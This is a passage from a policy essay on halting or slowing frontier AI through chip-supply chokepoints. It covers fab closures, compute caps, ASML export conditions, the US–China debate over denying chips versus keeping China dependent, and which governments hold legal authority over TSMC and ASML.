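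Krueger compares this with what governments might do otherwise. If dangerous AI slowly becomes cheaper to build, they may end up spying on everyone to find the people building it. If a disaster takes them by surprise, they may bomb data centres and risk a world war. The researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2023 that countries should be willing to bomb data centres, which many people considered a fringe view. Two years later Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who now leads Meta's superintelligence work, wrote that states might well resort to attacking rival AI projects. Krueger also thinks his plan gets harder every year, because chips and chipmaking knowledge spread, and better training methods let each remaining chip do more.

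In *AI is not inevitable*, the essay that introduced his nonprofit Evitable, Krueger says the world has already done something like this with nuclear weapons. The comparison is weaker than he suggests, because the nuclear non-proliferation treaty slowed the spread of the bomb but let five countries keep theirs, whereas Krueger wants to restrict the leading countries too. He replies that nobody has built superintelligence yet, so governments may be far more willing to stop it. That strengthens his case, but countries would still have to give up chips and models that their businesses and armies use every day.

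The same essay calls the barriers "political, not technical". That is true of closing TSMC's fabs, since an order from Taiwan's government would be enough, but finding several thousand undeclared chips in a warehouse is also a technical problem.

Krueger considers the US the main obstacle, because it leads in AI and AI hardware and is racing hardest to build superintelligence. He thinks an agreement between the US and China might be enough to persuade other countries to join. Trump's remarks in September support his view of the US. This is awkward for the plan, because the US government has the most influence over the supply chain and also the largest lead to lose.

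Krueger's list of the countries that matter (the US, Taiwan, the Netherlands and Germany) should also include South Korea, whose companies make most of the HBM, and Japan, whose companies supply EUV mask blanks and much of the other equipment. A longer list gives governments more places to intervene, but more of them would have to agree to a complete shutdown. He also includes the mines at Spruce Pine, North Carolina, as the source of most high-quality silicon, but they actually supply very pure quartz for the crucibles in which manufacturers melt silicon. When a hurricane closed the mines for some weeks in 2024, chipmakers kept producing from stocks.

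### What the argument depends on

The case for stopping AI at the chip factories combines claims that are well supported with others that are still open.

1. Training dangerous models takes very large numbers of AI chips. This fits the largest runs of 2025, though better methods reduce the number needed for a given capability every year.
2. Very few companies can make those chips or the machines behind them. The evidence for this is strong, above all for EUV machines.
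3. Governments can order these companies to stop. They have blocked sales to China, but none has tried to stop sales to everyone, so this is partly open.
4. China could not replace the missing supply for many years. This is open, and it depends on how many good processors and how much HBM Chinese fabs can make.
5. The chips that already exist would not be enough to go on training dangerous models, or governments could collect them. This is open.
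6. Inspectors could find hidden chips and fabs before they mattered. This is open too.
7. The US and China would agree, and the benefits would justify the cost. This is the most doubtful claim at present.

Few people in the debate dispute the first two claims, which campaigners usually stress. The proposal might still work even if one of the others were false. If Chinese fabs could supply a tenth of what TSMC does, for instance, a halt would still slow training a great deal, but it would slow American companies far more than Chinese ones unless China closed its fabs too.

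### A stop, a cap or conditional sales

Proposals to use the chip supply differ in what they ask of TSMC and ASML.

| Proposal | What fabs could still make | What inspectors would have to check |
|---|---|---|
| Close the advanced fabs | Older kinds of chip | That no advanced fab has reopened |
| Stop only AI chips | Processors for phones and computers | That no fab is making AI processors |
| Cap AI chips | A fixed amount of new computing power each year | How much each fab makes, and who receives it |
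| Sell only to approved buyers | As many AI chips as those buyers want | What the buyers do with them |

Krueger's wording covers the first two. TSMC's advanced fabs also make processors for phones and laptops, so a government could leave them open and forbid only AI chips. It could enforce the ban partly through HBM, which AI processors need and phones don't use. But a working fab could return to AI chips as soon as the ban ended, and new chips would appear within a year, since a wafer takes up to six months to process. A dismantled fab would take several years to rebuild. Closure is therefore harder for a later government to reverse, but it also ends production of chips unrelated to AI.

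A cap is less moderate than it sounds, because governments would have to set it very low or control who got the chips. Suppose they allowed a million H100s a year worldwide. If a hundred buyers got 10,000 each, each would need nearly four years to repeat the largest training runs of 2025. A buyer who got 100,000 would need less than five months. So the same total could permit ten frontier developers or none, depending on how governments divided it.

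The cap would also have to limit computing power rather than the number of chips. If the performance of a chip doubled every two years, the million chips made in the sixth year of the cap would have about six times the computing power of those made in the first. PauseAI's idea of freezing the capability of hardware would prevent this increase. Total computing power would still grow, because each year's million chips would add to those already in use.

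Enforcing a cap would need close inspection, while checking that a fab has shut down is much simpler. The processors for a large cluster amount to less than a day's output at one of TSMC's largest sites, so an inspector who only watched the building would miss them. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which makes undeclared production harder to hide from an inspector who can also check the memory makers' records.

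PauseAI's more recent demand would restrict ASML's customers rather than chip production. At a protest in Amsterdam on 13 December 2025, attended by about 25 people, PauseAI called on the Dutch government to make ASML supply only customers who had signed binding agreements committing them to a moratorium on superintelligence. These customers would also have to accept checks by an independent commission and require the same commitments of their own business customers.

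Most of the proposal's effect would come from the requirement about customers' customers. Only a handful of chipmakers buy EUV machines. If TSMC signed, it would have to refuse Nvidia's orders until Nvidia signed, and Nvidia would then have to refuse any AI company that had not signed. A Dutch condition on a few sales could therefore reach developers who have never dealt with ASML.

PauseAI says that its proposal would preserve AI for medical research, climate modelling and other science. It probably would, so the proposal would sacrifice much less than closing fabs would. But AI companies would go on accumulating chips. A company that broke its promise would already have the chips it needed, and the main penalty would be the loss of future supplies. That loss would severely hurt a company planning ten years ahead, but it would matter little to one that expects to have superintelligence in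 six months.

PauseAI also says that ASML has installed a way to shut its machines down remotely. If the Dutch government could order ASML to use it, a chipmaker such as TSMC that broke its commitments could lose the use of machines it already owns, a much larger penalty than a delay to its next order.

### The Compute Pause Button

PauseAI's founder, Joep Meindertsma, also worked on a more detailed design. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button", controls that would prevent anyone from training a model with more than a set amount of compute. Most of the mechanisms come from work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group whose researchers have also drafted a treaty on superintelligence.

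The proposed controls are divided into technical, traceability and regulatory interventions. The technical ones change the chips themselves. A chip could stop after a maximum number of FLOP, or connect only to a fixed set of other chips, so that nobody could combine thousands of small systems into a large cluster. With offline licensing, a chip would do a set amount of work and then stop until its owner obtained a new licence.

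Traceability means knowing where the chips are. Governments would monitor key materials and equipment, keep a global register of chips, and record each change of owner. Sellers would have to verify their customers' identities, as banks do, and check the chips' location after the sale. The regulatory interventions are production limits and export controls, which restrict how many chips reach the market and who may have them.

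Al Ramiah and colleagues compare the three to the legs of a tripod, which is likely to fall if one is missing. They also want rules, enforcement and verification for each, using taxes as an example. A tax code defines what people owe, employers withhold some of it from wages, and auditors look for evasion. For a production cap, governments would set the number of chips, license each fab's share, and compare its records with those of its suppliers and customers. If auditors found chips outside the licences, governments could seize them and fine the owner.

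The difficult part is choosing the threshold. The authors prefer a limit on compute to tests of what a model can do, because a test may miss a danger that nobody thought of. They mention two figures that are common in regulatory proposals: $10^{25}$ FLOP for a training run and $10^{20}$ FLOP a second for a cluster. These don't fit together very well. A hundred thousand H100s have a rated speed of $10^{20}$ FLOP a second, and at 40% of that speed they reach the limit for a training run in

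$$\frac{10^{25}}{0.4 \times 10^{20} \times 86{,}400} \approx 2.9\ \text{days}.$$

A cluster with a hundredth of the chips needed to meet the size threshold would reach the $10^{25}$ FLOP ceiling in under ten months, so an inspector who looked only for clusters above the threshold would miss many that could exceed the ceiling. The largest training runs of 2025 used about fifty times $10^{25}$ FLOP, so the ceiling would have ruled them all out.

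The threshold would also have to fall over time. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by two-thirds a year, a limit of $10^{25}$ FLOP would have to drop to about $10^{24}$ after two years to keep the same models out of reach. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel lower the limit whenever a developer matches an earlier model's performance with less compute. This seems sensible, but the panel would always be reacting to progress already made, and a developer might keep its best methods secret.

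Time is also a problem for the technical controls. The paper cites a forecast that AI companies could cross critical danger thresholds in 2027 or 2028, and acknowledges that some of the hardware changes aren't ready. A new AI chip usually takes two years or more to design, and most chips already in use would lack the new locks. If the forecast is right, governments would need production limits or a register of existing chips before the locks were widely in place. Krueger's plan avoids these complications by eliminating AI chips altogether. Governments wouldn't have to decide how much training is too much, but the chips' benefits would be lost too.

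### Europe acting alone

Halting or capping advanced chip production would be easier with American support, but that looks unlikely for now, so some people want Europe to start alone. One attraction is that AI companies couldn't escape the restrictions by moving abroad.

The forum post *The EU could hold AI capabilities development hostage if they wanted to* suggests that the EU stop exports of ASML's EUV machines and the Zeiss optics inside them. It argues that chipmakers would keep using the machines they had, but that production would eventually end because the machines need maintenance and parts from ASML. The proposal has since appeared in an opinion article arguing that only Europe can stop the AI race. AInauten, a news aggregator, summarises the article in *From Bill Gates to Bernie Sanders, most agree the AI arms race*. It describes the central idea as an EU export ban on ASML's machines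 that would force a pause, but objects that a ban would hit European industry first and speed up chip programmes in China and the US.

The philosopher Kritika Maheshwari and Otto Barten, who founded the Existential Risk Observatory, made a narrower proposal in the Dutch newspaper De Volkskrant in 2026. They would let ASML sell its most advanced machines only to organisations that uphold the rule of law and whose AI work is peaceful, safe, sustainable and "democratically controlled". Like PauseAI's demand, this sets a condition on buyers, but it requires judging their character rather than checking whether they have signed a moratorium. The Dutch government would have to decide what "democratically controlled" means, and its interpretation could exclude nearly every large AI company or none of them.

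Their main target was Terafab, Elon Musk's plan for a huge chip factory in Texas. Tom's Hardware's *ASML CEO says Elon Musk is 'very serious' about TeraFab chipmaking megaproject* puts the planned investment at $119 billion and reports that ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, has talked to Musk directly. Terafab is a good target for an export ban because a new company with no EUV machines couldn't make advanced chips unless it found a partner that already owned some, while TSMC could keep working for years with the machines it has. But stopping Terafab wouldn't keep Musk's companies from buying AI chips from Nvidia.

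A general European ban on EUV exports would fall on Taiwan, South Korea and the US, because China already can't buy EUV machines. It would slow the companies that supply American developers without slowing Chinese chipmakers, which is what people fear when they say that bad actors will continue. To avoid this, the Netherlands would also have to stop selling Chinese chipmakers the immersion DUV machines they rely on, along with parts and service.

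Europe also has less freedom to act than ASML's monopoly suggests. Casteels points out that export control is a national responsibility under EU law, so the decision belongs to the Dutch government. The EU can ban exports through sanctions, but every member state has to agree. ASML's revenue was more than €32 billion in 2025, and less than 1% of it came from Europe. The company builds its EUV light sources in San Diego, and the Dutch restrictions of 2019 and 2023 followed American pressure. Casteels concludes that the US has far more power over ASML than the Netherlands has.

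Casteels makes a good argument against expecting the Dutch to defy Washington, but it relies partly on the foreign direct product rule. That rule lets the US block sales of foreign goods that depend on American technology, but it doesn't let the US force a sale that the Dutch have forbidden. The US could retaliate by withholding the light sources for EUV machines, but then ASML couldn't build the machines for anyone, which is what supporters of a halt want. It would more likely retaliate in other ways, such as imposing tariffs or cutting off access to American AI. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for users outside the US, and Europeans lost access for nearly three weeks.

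Some Europeans would use ASML to get more AI rather than less. *Europa moet trachten wederkerigheid af te dwingen bij de VS* (Boekestijn, 2026) proposes withholding ASML's machines from the US unless Europe gets access to advanced American models, and talking to China if that fails. *L'Europe détient la clef de la course à l'IA* (Leicht, 2026) also argues that Europe should use ASML as leverage, and complains that Washington in practice dictates Europe's strategic export policy. The EU has begun to resist having American chip restrictions imposed on Europe, but its objection is about trade with China (Euronews, *EU pushes back against US bid to dictate China trade policy*, 2026). A government that used ASML to bargain for better models could hardly ask for a pause in the same negotiation.

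Paul van Gerven (2026) replied to Maheshwari and Barten in *You can't address AI's risks by banning ASML's exports*, published in the Dutch technology magazine Bits&Chips. He shares their worries about AI, but believes that only international agreements can meaningfully limit it. He is probably right that a Dutch ban alone would not, since it would work slowly, provoke the US and leave China's chipmakers unaffected unless it also covered DUV machines. But an international agreement also needs a means of enforcement, and control over ASML's machines is one of the few available. The Netherlands might also be able to refuse to supply a single buyer, such as Terafab, even if a general ban were impractical.

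An agreement can also begin with only some countries. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied. Seven countries that sold nuclear technology, including the US and the Soviet Union, then began to coordinate their export rules, and their group became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Since 1992 its members have generally refused to sell reactors or fuel to countries without nuclear weapons unless those countries open all their nuclear sites to inspection. The system has failed at times, as when Pakistan assembled a bomb programme from parts bought through front companies, but it has made such programmes slower and more expensive.

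PauseAI demands a similar arrangement, with chipmakers in place of countries. The Netherlands, Germany, Japan and the US could together apply it to most of the important chipmaking equipment without waiting for a universal treaty. The other three couldn't easily do it without the US, because American companies make much of the equipment and ASML builds its EUV light sources in California.

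## Withholding chips from rivals, or keeping rivals dependent on them

Krueger and PauseAI want to use the chip supply to stop everyone, but most of the argument in Washington is about China alone. One side would deny Chinese companies advanced chips, and the machines for making them, while the US and its allies go on building AI. The other side thinks this only pushes China to do without American and Dutch technology, and would rather keep China as a customer. Neither side is mainly interested in a pause, but the question they disagree on, how a rival reacts to losing its chips, matters a great deal for a joint halt.

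### The case for denial

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American ones, apparently for far less money, and many people decided that American chip controls had failed. Amodei (2025), in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, argued that the controls now mattered more. He said that companies don't spend less when training gets cheaper, because they put the savings into a better model. He expected AI that was better than almost all humans at almost everything in 2026 or 2027, and said it would still take millions of chips.

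Amodei thought the future depended on whether China, like the US, could get millions of chips. If it could, both countries would have models that greatly sped up science and technology. ArnoldIT's *A Case for Export Controls in the Wake of Deepseek Kerfuffle* (2025) quotes his warning that China might then put more of its talent and money into military uses and, with its large industrial base, take the lead "not just for AI but for everything". If China couldn't get the chips, the US and its allies would have such models to themselves for a while. Because AI can help build better AI, Amodei thought this temporary lead might become a lasting one. Maginative's *Anthropic's CEO Defends U.S. Export Controls* reports that he didn't want to deny China AI altogether.

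Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, imagines something like a country of geniuses in a data centre, with millions of copies of an AI model at work. *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that China could steal the first such models almost immediately. The post also gives the best reply, which is that China might not have enough chips to run them, since one copy needs few chips but millions need a great many. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is Existentially Important* doubts that the only options are an American AI dystopia and a Chinese one, though its writer would pick the American one.

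Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, made the case in more detail in his Senate testimony, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Chhabra, 2025). China has plenty of engineers, and in 2024 it added more than ten times as much electricity capacity as the US. Chhabra thinks it seriously lags only in chips. He thinks controlling chipmaking machines gives even more leverage over China than controlling chips, because a company can stockpile or smuggle finished chips, whereas a fab needs a full set of machines that are exceptionally hard to copy. He therefore wants allies to match the American rules, and wants Chinese fabs cut off from parts and servicing for their foreign machines.

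Chhabra told the senators that the best American-designed AI chips were about four times as capable as the best Chinese ones, and that American companies probably had about a hundred times as many made. The second figure looks too high. A US official had told Congress that June that Huawei, the main Chinese designer, could make at most 200,000 AI chips in 2025, and American companies sold several million, so the ratio was probably in the tens. But even if it was 25, American chips had a hundred times the total computing power of Chinese ones ($4 \times 25$), and selling China 1% of them would have doubled its supply of new computing power. This is the best argument against even modest sales, though it gets weaker as Chinese output grows.

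Amodei has since become blunter. When the Trump administration moved to let Nvidia sell China the H200, an improved version of the H100, he called the idea "crazy" and compared it to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea (Bloomberg, *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is 'Crazy'*, 2026). As Stan reported, Amodei used his September 2026 essay to ask Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and to act against smuggling and Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad.

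Many politicians agree with him. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records the Republican chairman, Tim Scott, saying that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut". The committee's senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, said she had yet to meet an American from either party who wanted the Chinese military to have American AI, apart from people like Huang and his friends in the administration.

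### What the lead is for

Supporters of withholding chips want a lead partly so that American companies have time to be careful. A company with a rival three weeks behind it can hardly spend six months testing a model. Amodei says that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work while keeping the American lead. Controls that slowed China would also let American companies pause for longer before losing their lead.

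But American companies could use their whole lead to race one another, and commercial pressure pushes them to do so. The lead gives them time to be careful only if a law or an agreement requires them to use it that way, which is why Amodei combines chip controls with limits on the pace of AI development at home.

Another purpose is bargaining. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), by Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein, argues that China won't sign a deal that puts it permanently in second place. It concludes that the US must be ready to threaten to throttle China's AI development, so that Beijing prefers a mutual deal to none.

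These two purposes conflict. The US can't offer to give up export controls if it wants to keep the lead they protect, and if it wants to trade them for a joint halt, it has to say what China would get and when. In November Amodei proposed working with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls", which sounds like an attempt to keep the lead. Chhabra is suspicious of bargains over chips. He describes a trap in which America supplies its best technology and Chinese officials ration rare earths and magnets in return, until China can make everything itself. The argument for bargaining is Salib and Goldstein's, and it is very different from Anthropic's, although some people use the two together.

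### The case for keeping China dependent

In July 2025 Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said America should sell China enough of its older chips, but not its best ones, to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. Programmers write AI software for Nvidia's chips with a set of tools called CUDA, and moving that software to another company's chips takes months of work and often makes it slower at first. If Chinese programmers stay with CUDA, Huawei has fewer customers for its own chips, less money for research and fewer people finding bugs. If they can't buy Nvidia's chips, they have to get their software working on Huawei's.

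Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has argued along these lines for years. In his *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) to the Senate committee, he was more careful, perhaps because the senators were investigating how his chips had reached China. He didn't ask for permission to sell there. He said that the US is best served when "the world's AI infrastructure is built on American technology", and that America should get the most advanced chips first and more of them than any other country. A government could follow both principles and still allow large chip sales to China. Chhabra also wants American technology to spread around the world, but not to China.

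Both Huang and Anthropic have commercial interests at stake. Nvidia earned about $17 billion from China and Hong Kong in its 2025 financial year, 13% of its revenue. Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models, as Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out in remarks that Stan reported. But Anthropic has also turned away paying customers by refusing to serve Chinese-owned companies anywhere.

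Nvidia's sales to China weaken Huawei only if they take customers away from it. If Chinese fabs sell every AI chip they can make, and AI companies want more, imported chips add to the domestic supply. China gains computing power now, and Huawei grows as fast as before. The argument for keeping China dependent on Nvidia holds only if Huawei can make more chips than it can sell, or if its customers are so reluctant to leave CUDA that they buy Chinese chips only when they have to.

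The Chinese government also seems determined not to become dependent on American chips. In September 2025 its internet regulator told large technology companies to stop buying a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. Chhabra says China has long had a policy of needing nothing from other countries while making them need China. He compares AI chips to 5G equipment, saying that foreign suppliers filled the gaps in China's industry until Chinese companies could push them out. Analytics India Magazine reports that Amodei understands why the US might spread its telecoms equipment abroad to tie other countries to its supply chains, but thinks AI is far too powerful for the same approach.

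ASML makes a better version of the argument. The MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress, would further restrict ASML's DUV sales to China. In October 2026 the company's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said the bill would speed up Chinese work on competing machines (Zhang, 2026, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*). ASML's chief executive, Fouquet, had given a similar warning in May (Global Times, 2026, *ASML CEO says tighter curbs to push China toward creating competing tools*).

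Besides money, a new toolmaker needs a fab that will put up with a bad machine for several years, report what goes wrong and try the next version. No fab manager would do this willingly while ASML's machines were for sale, because every failed wafer costs the fab money. An export ban removes that alternative, so Chinese fabs will use Chinese tools and tell the toolmakers what goes wrong. Chhabra seems to accept that toolmakers learn from their customers, since he wants to stop American fabs from buying Chinese tools partly because the purchases give Chinese toolmakers "invaluable information".

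ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its sales in 2026, so it too has a lot at stake. For now, it may have less at stake than that figure suggests, because it expects more orders than it can fill in 2027 as well and could offer many of the Chinese machines to other customers. Permanently losing the Chinese market to a local rival would hurt ASML much more than losing those sales now.

The drawback is that Chinese fabs can use the machines to make AI processors in the meantime. Suppose that an AI processor has 15 layers fine enough to need four exposures each on an immersion DUV machine, or 60 exposures per wafer. A machine that exposes 300 wafers an hour and runs half the time makes 3,600 exposures a day, enough for 60 wafers. With 12 good dies per wafer, the poor yield assumed earlier, it prints the finest layers of about 260,000 processors a year. So a sale that keeps China dependent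 for another year could also help it make the processors for two or three very large clusters. That is a large risk to take for a year of dependence, even though memory supply might still limit China's production.

The US can use China's dependence as leverage only by threatening to cut off the supply, and if it carries out the threat too often, China stops relying on that supply. After the US put commercial satellites under the same export rules as weapons in 1999, some European manufacturers began to design satellites without American parts and sold them to China. But China's dependence might last a long time if the US rarely cuts off the supply. ASML said in October that Chinese demand for chipmaking equipment was still strong, years after the first restrictions.

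### Have restrictions made Chinese firms more inventive?

ASML's prediction sounds plausible, but it's hard to test. The obvious method is to compare Chinese companies before and after the US restricted them, using similar unrestricted companies as a control. But the US picks companies because they are already ambitious, and the Chinese government then gives them extra money, so a rise in their research could be due to the restriction, the subsidy or a plan they already had. Patents are also a doubtful measure of research, since Chinese local governments have often paid companies to file them.

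In *Mapping U.S.-China Technology Decoupling* (2024), Pengfei Han, Wei Jiang and Danqing Mei used patents from both countries to measure how far their technologies had separated. Greater separation was associated with more patents in China, but also with lower productivity and market values for the firms. This fits the idea that companies cut off from foreign technology invent more themselves but do worse overall, because they are reinventing things they used to buy. The finding is a correlation across fields of technology, so it doesn't show how much research the chip controls caused.

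*Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (2024), by Matteo Crosignani and colleagues, follows American suppliers whose Chinese customers became subject to export controls. Those suppliers became more likely to drop Chinese customers, including ones that the US hadn't targeted, and together lost about $130 billion in market value. The finding about untargeted customers helps ASML's case. Chinese firms that aren't on a list also have reason to worry about their supplies, so the search for substitutes spreads well beyond the restricted companies.

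Both sides could cite Huawei's accounts. The US placed severe restrictions on the company in May 2019. Its research spending more than tripled between 2012 and 2018, to 102 billion yuan, then grew more slowly over the next six years, rising 77% to 180 billion. But research also rose from 14% of revenue to 21%, because Huawei kept spending after the restrictions badly damaged its phone business.

The Chinese government's spending supports ASML's view more clearly. China's national chip investment fund raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024. But the 2014 round came before the main controls, which shows that China already wanted its own chip industry. The controls probably added urgency and customers to an existing plan.

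China has also restricted exports that its rivals depend on. In 2010 it cut its export quotas for rare earths by about 40%. Laura Alfaro and colleagues (2025) found that innovation and exports then surged outside China in the industries that rely most on these metals, which is the effect ASML predicts. Yet fifteen years later China still refined about 90% of the world's rare earths, and when it restricted exports again in 2025, Washington suspended some of its own measures against China as part of a truce. So a restriction can spur invention and still leave the other side dependent for many years. EUV machines are much harder to replace than refined metals, although China is also trying much harder than the West did after 2010.

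### Beijing's reply

China's commerce ministry called Amodei's September essay "further proof" that the US wanted technological hegemony in AI. The state-owned newspaper Global Times quoted three researchers who agreed. One of them, Xiang Ligang, complained that Amodei wants to restrict China's chips, computing power and models and openly hopes to widen the American lead, even though he admits that pacing AI will eventually need China's cooperation.

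Xiang has a point, but it isn't absurd to compete and cooperate at once. The US and the Soviet Union negotiated limits on nuclear weapons while each kept its best technology from the other. In September 2026, with export controls in force, the White House announced an AI incident hotline with China, which Amodei welcomed. But both countries would have to give up far more to halt frontier training than to run a hotline.

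The complaint is strongest when narrowed to what China would get in return. Soviet negotiators could see what they would gain by signing, because the limits applied to both countries. Amodei's essays ask China to limit itself but offer no relief from the controls. Beijing could easily see that as a request to accept second place twice, once through the controls and again through the agreement. Salib and Goldstein's plan at least tries to avoid this problem.

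### Would controls bring a joint halt closer?

Some people say China will negotiate once the race looks lost, while others say it won't trust a country that is trying to hold it back. Both effects could be real, so it helps to include them in the same calculation.

Suppose that winning the race is worth 100 to either country and losing it is worth nothing. A halt that both of them keep is worth 40 to each. Let $p$ be a country's chance of winning, $d$ the chance that the race ends in a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing, and $q$ the chance that the other country keeps its word. If the other country cheats, count that as losing. A country does better by signing if

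$$40q > 100\,p\,(1-d).$$

If $d$ is 30% and the race is even, $p$ is 0.5 and the right-hand side is 35, so each country should sign only if it is about 88% sure that the other will comply. If chip controls cut China's chance of winning to 20%, the right-hand side falls to 14, and China should sign if it is at least 35% sure. The controls could therefore more than halve China's trust in the other country and still leave China more willing to sign than before.

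But the same controls raise America's chance of winning to 80%. America's right-hand side becomes 56, so it shouldn't sign even if it trusts China completely. A halt would look better than racing only if America put the risk of catastrophe above 50%. These numbers are invented, but Trump has already given the American lead as a reason not to work with China.

The same calculation can include Salib and Goldstein's warning about second place. If a halt froze the American lead, it might be worth only 20 to China, which would then need to be 70% sure that the US would comply. The US could make up the difference by offering, for example, chips for hospitals and universities, subject to inspection. Good verification would help in every case by raising $q$.

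The closest precedent may be the dispute over medium-range missiles in Europe. In 1979 NATO announced that it would deploy new American missiles and offered talks to limit such missiles on both sides. When the first ones arrived in late 1983, the Soviet Union walked out of the talks. It came back in 1985, under a new leader, and in 1987 it agreed with the United States to destroy all their land-based missiles of that range. Pressure seems to have worked, but only after making things worse for more than a year, and NATO had said from the start what it would give up. The process also took eight years, and AI is moving so fast that supporters of withholding chips may not have that long.

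Pressure can also backfire. Bauschard asks how China would react if the US got the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants. In 1941 the US cut off the oil Japan's forces depended on. Japan's leaders saw their reserves shrinking and decided to attack while they still could. China isn't as short of chips as Japan was of oil, and most of its economy runs on chips it can still buy or make. Still, the comparison suggests that a country that thinks it is losing may look for options other than signing an agreement.

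### What each side predicts

| | If denial works | If dependence works better |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese AI chips | Output grows but falls further behind American output | Output and quality jump after each new restriction |
| Chinese lithography | Machines stay years behind, above all in EUV | Local machines start to replace ASML's in Chinese fabs |
| When the US eases controls | Chinese AI companies speed up, and local chipmakers lose little | Chinese buyers go back to imports, and local chipmakers lose orders |
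| Other countries | They have little reason to buy Chinese AI chips | Chinese suppliers win customers abroad |
| Diplomacy | China shows more interest in limits as it falls behind | China refuses limits, or retaliates with controls of its own |

Both sides expect Chinese chipmaking to improve, so evidence that it has improved won't do much to resolve their disagreement. The more important questions are how fast it improves compared with American output, and whether it improves faster after export rules are tightened than after they are loosened. The H200 decision could help test this. If Huawei kept selling everything it could make while China imported Nvidia's chips, the argument for selling would be much weaker.

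Both sides could also be right, but about different periods. Withholding chips reduces China's computing power immediately, while a domestic industry takes years to build. Xiang, who attacked Amodei's essay, expects Chinese lithography to become gradually more competitive between 2028 and 2030. Amodei expected the decisive AI systems in 2026 or 2027. If he is right, a Chinese rival to ASML in 2030 would come too late to matter much to his argument. Someone who wants chip limits to support a pause of ten or twenty years has far more reason to take ASML's warning seriously.

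## Who can order TSMC and ASML to stop: export controls from 2018 to 2026

Washington has led the effort to keep chips and chipmaking machines from China, although neither TSMC nor ASML is an American company. Each company answers first to its own government. American officials have succeeded partly by persuading those governments and partly through the foreign direct product rule, which extends US export controls to goods made abroad with American technology.

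### Who has authority over each company

ASML needs a licence from the Dutch government to export a listed machine. Most of the list comes from the EU's dual-use regulation, which covers goods with both civilian and military uses. The EU list includes EUV machines and largely copies lists that about 40 countries agree on through the Wassenaar Arrangement. The EU maintains its list, but national governments decide on each licence application and can add goods of their own on security grounds, as the Dutch did with DUV machines in 2023.

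The EU also has a general authorisation that lets exporters send most listed goods to the US, Japan and a few other close partners without applying each time. This makes it harder to use ASML to limit AI developers everywhere. Under existing rules, the Dutch government could refuse a licence for an EUV machine bound for Taiwan or South Korea, but it would probably need another legal basis to block a shipment to Elon Musk's Terafab in Texas.

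Export law doesn't let the Dutch government stop ASML from building machines, but a 1952 emergency law might come closer to giving it that power. In September 2025 the government used that law to give itself a veto over major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in Nijmegen. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, car makers ran short of chips, and the Dutch government suspended the order after seven weeks.

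TSMC needs Taiwanese permits to export advanced chips to certain buyers. Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC to the list of those buyers only in June 2025, nearly five years after an American rule ended TSMC's sales to Huawei. Taiwan's government also approves TSMC's foreign factories and requires the company to keep its newest processes in Taiwan. The government has tried once to use chip exports as leverage on its own initiative, when it restricted exports to South Africa in September 2025 after that country downgraded Taiwan's office there. It suspended the restriction two days later.

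| Government | Power over ASML | Power over TSMC |
|---|---|---|
| The Hague | Grants or refuses export licences | Can withhold ASML's machines and parts |
| Brussels | Maintains the common list, but doesn't decide on licences | None |
| Taipei | None | Controls exports and foreign factories, and could close the fabs in Taiwan |
| Washington | Controls American parts, including EUV light sources, and can claim authority over whole machines | Can forbid sales to named buyers, and can withhold American machines and parts |

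### How American parts or software bring a foreign machine under US law

The US Commerce Department runs the American export control system and can claim authority over a foreign product because of what it contains or how it was made.

The test of contents is a percentage:

$$\text{American share} = \frac{\text{value of controlled American parts and software}}{\text{price of the machine}}$$

"Controlled" means that the parts would need a licence to go to China on their own. Suppose ASML sells an immersion machine for €70 million and it contains €9 million of controlled American parts. Those parts make up about 13% of the price, which is below the usual 25% threshold for China, so only the Dutch government decides whether the machine can be sold there. But the Commerce Department can set the threshold at zero for a particular kind of machine, and then a single controlled part is enough to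 bring the machine under American export rules.

The foreign direct product rule, which dates from 1959, extends US export controls to some foreign-made goods because of the American technology used to make them. Suppose Huawei designs a processor and orders it from TSMC. The finished chip has no American parts and never enters the US. However, TSMC deposits films on the wafer with machines from Applied Materials, a Californian company, so the chip is the direct product of a plant that relies on American technology. Since 2020 TSMC has needed an American licence to sell Huawei such a chip. The restriction also depends on the customer, so TSMC can make a similar chip for Apple on the same machines without a licence.

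In December 2024 the Commerce Department extended this reasoning to the chips inside chipmaking machines. A lithography machine contains many ordinary chips that control its motors and sensors, and almost every fab uses American equipment. Nearly every advanced machine therefore falls under the rule, wherever its maker is based. The department exempted machines exported from the Netherlands and Japan, but it could withdraw the exemption.

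American officials can't physically shut down a fab in Taiwan. TSMC complies with American export controls because it needs machines, parts and engineers from American companies, and ASML complies because it needs its light sources from San Diego. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* points out that a company that broke the rules could lose these supplies, pay heavy fines or have assets seized. In 2023 the hard-drive maker Seagate paid $300 million for selling drives to Huawei in breach of the foreign direct product rule.

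### From one machine to a whole country, 2018–2022

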